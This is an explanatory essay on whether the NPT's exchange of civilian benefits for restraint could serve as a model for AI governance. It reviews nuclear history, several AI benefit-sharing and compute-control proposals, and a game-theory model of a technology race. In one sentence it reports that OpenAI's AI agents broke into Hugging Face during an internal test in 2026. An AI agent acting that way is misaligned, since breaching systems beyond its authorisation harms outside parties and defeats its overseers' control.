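# A Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain for AI: shared benefits in exchange for restraint

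## What was the nuclear bargain, and did it work?

A non-proliferation bargain for artificial intelligence (AI) would give countries without the most advanced AI systems a share in the benefits if they accept limits on building their own. The model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world's countries gave up the right to make nuclear weapons. In return, they got promises of help with civilian nuclear technology, such as power reactors and medical uses, and of negotiations towards disarmament. Diplomats and scholars often call this exchange a "grand bargain". It took more than twenty years to reach, and the first attempt was much more ambitious.

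### The plan that failed in 1946

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and influential people in its government seriously considered giving them up. A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan. They did not think inspections would be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations body control all the raw material for bombs and run every activity with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Countries would keep their own power plants and civilian research. The UN body would supply those plants with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed no one could use in a weapon.

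The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, the Baruch Plan, to the UN on June 14, 1946. He wanted punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, before the United States gave up much. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months, and enforcement afterward. His proposal also kept the veto. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, neither side compromised in the next six months. In the December vote ten countries supported the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

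Much of the disagreement was over who should go first. The United States would not hand over its bombs before it had controls it trusted, and the Soviet Union would not open itself to inspection while the Americans still had bombs. This dispute does not fully explain the failure, though. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and both governments' use of the negotiations largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

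### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower tried something smaller. In his *“Atoms for Peace” Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations*, Eisenhower (1953) admitted that the American monopoly had ended and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it and give it out for farming, medicine and electricity in "power-starved areas". Part of the appeal was that the scheme could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, which had helped to sink the Baruch Plan.

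Eisenhower hoped the contributions would begin to reduce the destructive power of the stockpiles, but he did not ask the recipient countries to renounce nuclear weapons. Atoms for Peace was at most half of a grand bargain, since it offered benefits without requiring restraint.

The agency he proposed became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 countries approved its statute in October 1956 and it came into being in July 1957. The statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure "so far as it is able" that no one uses its help for a military purpose. The second duty covered only assistance that the agency provided, requested or supervised, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another that no outsider ever saw. The uranium bank also remained minor, and most of the technology moved through deals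 between governments.

### Who gives what under the treaty

The NPT offered the benefits in exchange for a promise of restraint. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles, and seven of them matter most for this exchange.

| Article | Who it binds | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to no one, and do not help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them |
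| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Do not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all nuclear material in peaceful use; export to these states only under safeguards |
| IV | All parties | Respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and help with equipment, materials and information |
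| VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| IX | All parties | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 |
| X | All parties | Any party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests |

The obligations are lopsided. A country without nuclear weapons must start negotiating a safeguards agreement on a fixed timetable, and the safeguards cover all its peaceful nuclear material. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty to accept inspection. Article IV sets no quantities, prices or dates and asks for active co-operation only from parties "in a position to do so", and Article VI sets no deadline.

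The date in Article IX limits the nuclear-weapon states to five: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any country that built a bomb later can join the treaty only by giving it up. Changing the rule would take an amendment, which any of the five can block.

Articles II, IV and X also fit together awkwardly. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. A country could get most of the way to a weapon with civilian equipment, under inspection, and then withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice. The non-nuclear states had some leverage at first, because the treaty's initial term was 25 years. They gave that up in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

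People do not always mean the same trade when they talk about the "grand bargain". In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a formal model of technology races, Stafford and Trager focus on civilian technology, with countries getting help with reactors in exchange for not building bombs. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a different exchange in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in which other countries stay non-nuclear if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. The treaty contains both promises, and they have fared differently.

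### Nine nuclear states

The usual case for the treaty's success starts with Kennedy's warning in *The President's News Conference* (1963). He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine 25 at some point in the 1970s. SIPRI counts nine today: the five that the treaty recognises; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined; and North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has grown to 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

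Nine is far fewer than the 25 Kennedy feared, but the comparison makes the treaty look more successful than it was. Kennedy was answering a question about a nuclear test ban, and he attached the condition "unless we are successful". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did agree a partial test ban that summer. Stafford and Trager also use a better comparison, which is that about 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. Ten would be more accurate, since South Africa built a few and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. That leaves about thirty countries that could have the bomb and do not.

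### Did the civilian benefits cause the restraint?

Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important factor for countries "like Egypt and Ukraine". Both examples are plausible, but other factors could also explain them. Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, when it wanted to buy Western power reactors. That timing fits the theory well, but Egypt had also made peace two years earlier with Israel, the neighbour whose nuclear programme worried it most.

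Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia. In return it received fuel for its power stations, a direct swap of weapons for civilian benefits. But it also got American money, and assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. Article IV had not been enough on its own, and even the fuel came through a separate deal.

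The main rival explanation is security. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them, so they had less need for one. Stafford and Trager concede that these "nuclear umbrellas" contributed. Another possible explanation is pressure from the superpowers. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but gave up the plan after the United States put both the alliance and the financing of a civilian reactor in doubt. This case is hard to assign to one explanation, since the threat over the reactor worked only because South Korea wanted the reactor. Civilian help may have mattered less as a reward for signing than as something a supplier could later take away.

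Counting every country that signed as a success also overstates the bargain's effect, because many of them did not want a bomb in the first place and would have gone without one even if the nuclear powers had offered nothing in return.

### Did the help spread the bomb?

A harsher criticism is that the benefits undermined the restraint. The standard example is India. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and in May 1974 exploded a nuclear device. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. People took this idea seriously at the time. Article V of the NPT offers members the benefits of such explosions, which people hoped to use for digging and mining.

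India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The reactor deal also predated the IAEA, and the reactor was not under international inspection. The test is therefore strong evidence against sharing nuclear technology in return for little more than a pledge of peaceful use, as under Atoms for Peace. It is weaker evidence against the treaty, which requires safeguards on such exports.

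Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that the problem goes well beyond India. Fuhrmann statistically compared more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, with the countries' later weapons efforts. Countries that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to get them. Fuhrmann found the same tendency even for help less obviously worrying than a plutonium plant, such as training scientists or supplying research or power reactors.

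It is unclear how much of this is cause and effect, because suppliers chose whom to help. In a companion study of the same kind of agreements, Fuhrmann found that they favoured their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the supplier was a democracy, other democracies. A country that is useful to a great power because it has a dangerous neighbour also has its own reasons to want a bomb, and a government that already wants one has a reason to ask for reactors. Statistical controls can account for some of this, but probably not all. The outcome is also rare. Fewer than ten countries acquired nuclear weapons in those fifty years, against more than 2,000 agreements, so the typical agreement led to no bomb and much of the result depends on a handful of cases.

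Other researchers challenged Fuhrmann in the same journal a year later (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). Matthew Kroenig's own research attributes the danger to a narrower class of transfers: plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, bomb-grade material, and weapon designs. The political scientist Nicholas Miller later argued that civilian programmes also discourage countries from building a bomb, because they draw foreign attention and give a government more to lose from sanctions. On balance, it seems safer to make the narrower claim that civilian help gives a country skills it would need for a bomb, but whether it builds one depends heavily on its enemies and on who is watching.

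### Were the promises kept?

Members did get the peaceful nuclear technology that Article IV promised, but it is unclear whether the treaty was the reason, given how much suppliers cared about alliances. India, which never signed, is again the embarrassing case. In 2008 the main exporting countries exempted it from their rule against nuclear trade with states that refuse full safeguards, so it can now buy reactors and fuel. Some members also complain that the IAEA neglects its first job, helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) objected that most of the agency's regular budget goes to safeguards, which leaves technical help dependent on extra contributions. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, since the IAEA's board has found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. But technical help does depend on voluntary money, and developing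 countries raised the problem long before this dispute.

Article VI has a worse record. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and, by SIPRI's estimate, 12,187 in January 2026. Most of that reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the reduction may be over. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China now has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and France has ordered an increase in its own. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

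The NPT's five-yearly Review Conference ended in New York on May 22, 2026 without an agreed outcome. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a line saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

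The drafting may be more telling than the final quarrel. Despite their hostility to one another, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the text, according to Flatoff and Kimball. The United Nations lists what disappeared or became weaker, including calls for a successor to New START, criticism of the growth of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. So even if the conference had agreed on a final document, its disarmament commitments would have been weak.

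None of this releases any country from the treaty. At the time of the conference, North Korea was the only one to have announced its withdrawal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the legal obligations remain. She also told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep honouring their side of the bargain while Article VI went unfulfilled.

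## Who has proposed an AI version, and what would each side give?

Many people who cite the nuclear model for AI want only an inspection agency. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed a similar idea a few weeks later. Such an agency could be useful, but it offers countries nothing in return for restraint. A grand bargain has to make access to AI conditional on a country either not developing AI above some level or developing it only under agreed limits. Fewer proposals do that, and they differ on whether the leading countries should accept restraints too.

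### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), an early version named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies found a club that most other countries could join. Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, to a common safety standard. The countries that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would also work together to keep outsiders from building or obtaining high-risk systems, partly by withholding the specialised chips and cloud computing that developers need.

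These commitments support each other. The shared benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the controls on outsiders stop a country from staying out and undercutting members with laxer rules. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so a central organisation would write the standards and members would put them into national law. Expert inspections and reviews by other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

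This is milder restraint than the NPT requires. Members could still build frontier AI if they met the standards, which would also apply to American companies. Models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the scheme. Since few countries could afford to build frontier AI, most members would in practice give up the chance to attract developers with weaker rules. That makes the promise easy for most of them to make, but also less valuable.

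O'Keefe acknowledges that the scheme works best if private companies build the most advanced AI and governments regulate them in good faith, and that getting governments to police their own projects would be much harder. Benefit sharing could also go wrong if a country collected chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) and then left the scheme. India did something similar with its Canadian reactor. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but concedes that the scheme would be seriously weakened if China stayed out and learned to make its own advanced chips.

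Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, stays closer to the nuclear design by separating the inspectors from the treaty. An International AI Agency would write safety rules, check compliance and promote access to AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement", which adapts the NPT's rule on nuclear exports, would give countries a reason to co-operate with the agency. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant, but could reconsider if the country later complied.

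To comply, a country would need its own system for overseeing the largest training runs, the computations that produce new models. Belfield describes a system in which developers notify their government before starting a run above a set size. Compulsory risk assessments, official approval and audits of data centres could be added over time. As with Chips for Peace, countries could still build models, but under supervision.

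Belfield's plan begins with a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory onwards, which could start with reports from just six companies. Random audits and security features built into the chips would follow. Exporters would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades, as the nuclear ones did.

The agreement has an advantage that Atoms for Peace lacked. A research reactor can run for decades after the supplier leaves, but AI chips fall behind within a few years or even months, so a member that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying and cannot simply stock up and quit. A member that quit could still keep any model it had already trained. This assumes that a few suppliers can keep controlling advanced chips.

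Part of what a country would receive is relief from a barrier that the suppliers put up themselves, since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Belfield expects some resentment and mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might object. The agreement could also draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Belfield answers that the export controls already exist and are likely to last, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to get them loosened. This defence is reasonable only while the controls stay strict, because a country that can buy the chips without an agreement has little reason to sign one.

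### A club of AI powers

The closest copy of the NPT is a scheme called "NPT+", which three political scientists describe but do not fully endorse in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). A few major powers would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading, and agree on norms for using it among themselves. They would compensate other countries with economic help, and might also let them use advanced AI remotely, without holding a copy of the model. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think such a scheme probably could not avoid dividing countries into haves and have-nots.

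Their main argument for it is that it is feasible. Powerful countries like agreements that protect their lead, and tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than checking what a country does in its own laboratories. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changed the balance of power far less than the first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with verified limits that would bind the major powers too. They found no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no good substitute. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is not a clear case, because the major powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them, and because the convention had no system of verification. The Soviet Union broke it flagrantly. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in 1972, when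 they did not work well, and left the treaty once they began to look practical. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size and number of battleships, may be a closer precedent, although navies could spend the money on cruisers and submarines instead.

The other alternative is an international monopoly, in which one body controls the most advanced AI and the inputs needed to make it. This revives the failed American plan of 1946. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because inspectors would not have to judge whether each national project was permitted. But any state that took control of the body would gain enormous power.

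A partial monopoly can also include a bargain, as in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match humans at nearly all mental work.) The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would invest in a joint project and ban all frontier training outside it. Non-members "in good standing" would receive shares in the project and other benefits, while countries that lost that standing would lose all AI-related trade. A shareholding is a much more definite promise than anything in Article IV of the NPT. But votes would depend on the size of a country's stake, so the main investors would remain in charge.

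A more basic problem with NPT+, which Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise, is that it reduces the number of countries taking risks but leaves the major powers free to take them. That was tolerable with nuclear weapons because, once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after an attack, more warheads added little. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learn to make some class of systems reliably safe and gain little by going beyond it. But if riskier systems keep bringing large advantages, limiting the number of countries that build them only delays the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought it was too early to say which would happen, or which of the three schemes was most feasible.

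Events since then have made the risks that the leaders themselves pose harder to ignore. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that in the summer of 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping frontier AI out of other countries would not have prevented this.

### Offers from the companies

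Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more openly strategic bargain in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei calls this a bit like Atoms for Peace. Eventually, the coalition's rivals would find it better to stop competing and accept the benefits too.

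The comparison with Eisenhower is loose, since his offer included the Soviet Union and did not ask the recipients to take sides. In Amodei's plan, most countries would give political support and only the rivals would give restraint, so the plan trades benefits for restraint mainly in its last step. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it is against America's own security interests, essentially because nobody knows how to control the AI that the coalition would be racing to build.

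In July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to proposing an exchange than the company had in 2023. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", in a *Financial Times* article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would also oversee the AI companies and protect against commercial pressure to race.

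The proposal barely passes the test, since access depends on following the rules. It is unclear whether those rules would limit what a country could develop or only how it used what it received. If they covered only use, the forum would resemble a supplier's terms of service more than a non-proliferation treaty. Altman also runs one of the companies whose products the forum would distribute. Still, the proposal would place the companies under outside supervision, which is more than the nuclear powers accepted in the NPT.

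### The response in 2026

No government has taken up a full exchange of benefits for restraint. On September 23, 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman told the Council that the world needed common standards for testing AI and assessing its risks, and fast reporting of incidents. These would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. But in Stanciuc's account, Altman did not repeat the July offer of access for those who follow the rules. Amodei also called for global co-operation.

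The day before the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation on AI at the UN, President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI and intends to keep its lead over China and everyone else (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). His position is a serious obstacle because most of the proposals rely on American companies, chips or diplomacy.

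The United States is willing to withhold AI, however. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both. SiliconANGLE also reports that OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government had approved. So Washington already had some of the control over access that a bargain would need, but was not using it to obtain restraint from other countries.

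In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international AI agreement called the "Manchester Compact". Its proposed subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The work on beneficial use could develop into benefit sharing, but the announced outline does not make access to AI a reward for restraint.

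### Deals that bind the leaders

Two recent plans would require much more of the leading AI countries than the NPT required of the nuclear powers, but their requirements are nearly opposite.

The stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all mental work, would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would stop training large AI models and then get everyone else to stop. The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Belfield estimates that GPT-4,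 which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. Countries could keep using existing models but could not train another with that much computation.

Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves, because each year better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach the same ability to about a third. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. It requires any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

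Other countries would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would get no AI chips and could face sanctions, or even action to disrupt a dangerous project. The preamble, like the NPT's, includes a promise to preserve the technology's benefits. But the central trade is between the United States and China, each of which stops because the other does. They would still have special status as the first members of the governing council, each with a veto over its decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the deal would give up the American lead and that the political will for it did not exist.

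The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026, describes slowing the AI race rather than halting it. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They would make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. Unlike the nuclear powers under the NPT, the leaders would give away their methods and rely on controlling chips to keep development safe.

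Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains how the plan would work in a personal post, *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). The two countries would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. But these countries would have little say, and Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. This may be realistic about power, but benefits offered as a gesture are easier to withdraw than benefits owed in exchange for restraint.

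The generosity towards China could also make the plan fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the open research and the time to catch up that would attract China would also make the deal unacceptable to the United States. But China would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment.

The table sets out the terms of each proposal. "Leaders" are the countries whose companies or agencies build frontier AI.

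| Proposal | Who is restrained | What they receive | What enforces the deal | What the leaders owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | All members, through safety rules; outsiders, through denial | Shared benefits; continued access to chips and software | Expulsion and loss of access | The same safety rules; contributions to benefit sharing |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that want advanced chips | The right to import them; help with skills and computing | Export refusals, based on an agency's findings | Their own safety rules and audits |
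| Emery-Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | Countries outside the club | Economic help; possibly remote access to AI | Export controls and pressure from major powers | Norms of use and compensation, but no halt |
| Forethought: joint project | Members, outside the project; probably non-members too | Shares in the project and other benefits | Loss of AI-related trade | No separate frontier training; a share of the returns |
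| Amodei: coalition of democracies | Rivals, eventually | The benefits of AI | Military superiority and denial of chips | Sharing of benefits, but no halt |
| Altman: US-led forum | Participants, under rules still to be set | Access to AI | Loss of access, by implication | Supervision of their companies |
| Scher and colleagues: halt on superintelligence | Everyone | Security; AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Inspections, denial of chips, sanctions, disruption | To stop as well |
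| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Everyone, under a rising ceiling | Open research, access to AI, data centres, a share of the wealth | Joint control of chips; the threat of destroying data centres | To slow down, publish research and let others catch up |

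## Would both sides have reason to keep the deal?

No court or police force could make the United States or China keep an AI bargain, so it would last only while each side did better by keeping it than by breaking it. Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model of a technology race to work out when that happens. In their model, it depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is, and a bigger lead can make a deal harder.

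### A leader and a laggard

The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge. The gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each country chooses whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A country that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause an accident, which harms both countries.
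3. If a discovery takes a country past an unknown threshold, that country has "transformative AI" and the race ends. From then on the winner receives a gain in every period and the loser pays a cost.
4. If the race is still on, the country that is ahead can give some of its knowledge to the other.

Knowledge is valuable even before anyone reaches the threshold. A country gets the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, but half the benefit if both countries have it. The leader therefore loses something by sharing, even if the laggard never catches up.

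Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the deal ends permanently and the race resumes. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

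Stafford and Trager work through an example with these numbers, which are illustrations and not estimates:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor (what 1 received next period is worth now) | 0.95 |
| Chance that a period of research brings a discovery | 0.4 |
| Chance that a new discovery by the country in front reaches the threshold | 0.1 |
| Expected accident cost to each country, for each country doing research | 0.25 |
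| Benefit of one discovery, per period | 0.9 |
| Winner's gain, per period | 1 |
| Loser's cost, per period | 4 |

With these numbers and no deal, the laggard would race however far behind it was, even with no hope of winning. Catching up by one discovery is worth 0.45 a period to the laggard, starting next period and lasting forever, for a discounted total of 8.55. Research succeeds 40% of the time, so a period of research gains the laggard 3.42 on average. It loses only 1.25 by doing that research, including the accident damage it does to itself.

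Whether the two countries can agree depends on how many discoveries the leader is ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard refuses the deal, because it has a fair chance of winning and winning is worth 5 a period more than losing. If the leader is two ahead, both countries prefer the deal. If it is three or more ahead, the leader breaks the deal, because keeping a discovery to itself gains it 0.45 a period and the laggard is too far behind for the danger of losing the race to outweigh that gain. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the "Goldilocks effect".

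Higher stakes can make agreement easier. If losing the race reduces a side's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader always refuses it because it has less to fear from a race.

Large immediate benefits from ordinary AI make agreement harder. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind either drops out or accepts a deal. As the benefits grow, the laggard gains more from its own research and the leader gains more from keeping discoveries to itself. The range of gaps between them at which both would cooperate shrinks and eventually disappears. This is a bad sign for a real AI deal, because being ahead in AI is already very profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some of that valuation is a bet on future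 systems, but the benefits of ordinary AI don't seem small.

### Why cash may not work

If the leader simply paid the laggard to stay out of the race, both sides would have reason to break the deal. A laggard that stops research and receives only money falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually it would be too far behind to bother racing even without the payments, so the leader would stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard would return to racing shortly before that point, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still. If both sides reason backwards like this, they never make the deal. One large payment at the start is no better, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

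Shared knowledge avoids this problem because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays constant. The laggard could always go back to racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. Cash works in some versions of the model, including a few where sharing knowledge does not. Cash tends to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off.

The deal is stable because the restrained country can still build the dangerous technology, but a non-proliferation agreement is meant to remove that ability. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention remote use of an AI model as a way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Remote use has the same weakness as cash, though, so the access that Altman's forum would offer might be a weak basis for a lasting bargain.

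### Many laggards and two leaders

The real world has more than two players. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identified the United States and China as the main frontier AI states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also trying to reach the frontier. Most other countries are so far behind that a leading state has little reason to offer them benefits in exchange for restraint.

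The NPT had the same problem, and a few capable countries solved it for the rest. By the end of 1966 the Americans and Soviets had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons that promised no civilian help. The countries that objected included several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. They insisted on access to peaceful technology, and the superpowers added it to a treaty open to every country. Stafford and Trager treat this as a bargain between two groups, which is reasonable as long as each group acts together. In AI, a country like France might do better with a private deal with Washington, which would leave poorer countries with less bargaining power.

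Cheating also gets harder to punish as the number of recipients grows. If one country out of a hundred cheats, ending the whole deal punishes the 99 that kept their word. Expelling only the cheat, as "Chips for Peace" proposes, is more sensible, but that country keeps any knowledge it has already received and can pass it on.

Having two leaders may be the bigger difficulty, since a country that dislikes one supplier's conditions can turn to the other. In July 2026, Ng and Chan reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that China had set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. The founding members include Indonesia and Brazil as well as Russia, according to bne IntelliNews'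 *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026).

These offers are modest, with only 5,000 training places for all developing countries. China's open models matter more. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the same conference. The model ranked behind only two of Anthropic's Claude models on one index of AI performance, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Users can download and modify it, and it is much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Running it still costs money, because a model of that size needs a lot of computing power.

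None of this requires restraint. A Chinese co-operation initiative described by the World Internet Conference (2026) aims to help partner countries build "independent innovation capabilities", which is close to the opposite of restraint. An American offer of access in exchange for restraint would therefore have to be more attractive than a nearly comparable model that comes without that condition.

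A worldwide bargain would probably need the United States and China to agree on terms first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. Ng and Chan report that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. But China is unlikely to accept the laggard's side of the bargain, which is restraint in exchange for shared benefits. Kimi K3 is good enough that China looks more like a country one discovery behind the leader, which would rather race, so a deal would have to limit both countries.

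### What could a leader share?

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Each has practical limits. Chips are of little use without engineers and reliable electricity. Access doesn't help the third of the world's population without a dependable internet connection, and in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Money is the most flexible, but rich countries have a poor record of giving it. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. António Guterres has said the UN will propose a global AI development fund (Caixin Global, 2026), which would face the same problem.

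For a bargain, it also matters what happens to the benefits after one side breaks its word.

| What the leader shares | If the recipient breaks the deal | If the leader breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | It keeps them until they are out of date | It keeps them, but gets no new ones |
| Model weights and training methods | It keeps them for good | It keeps them, but gets no newer ones |
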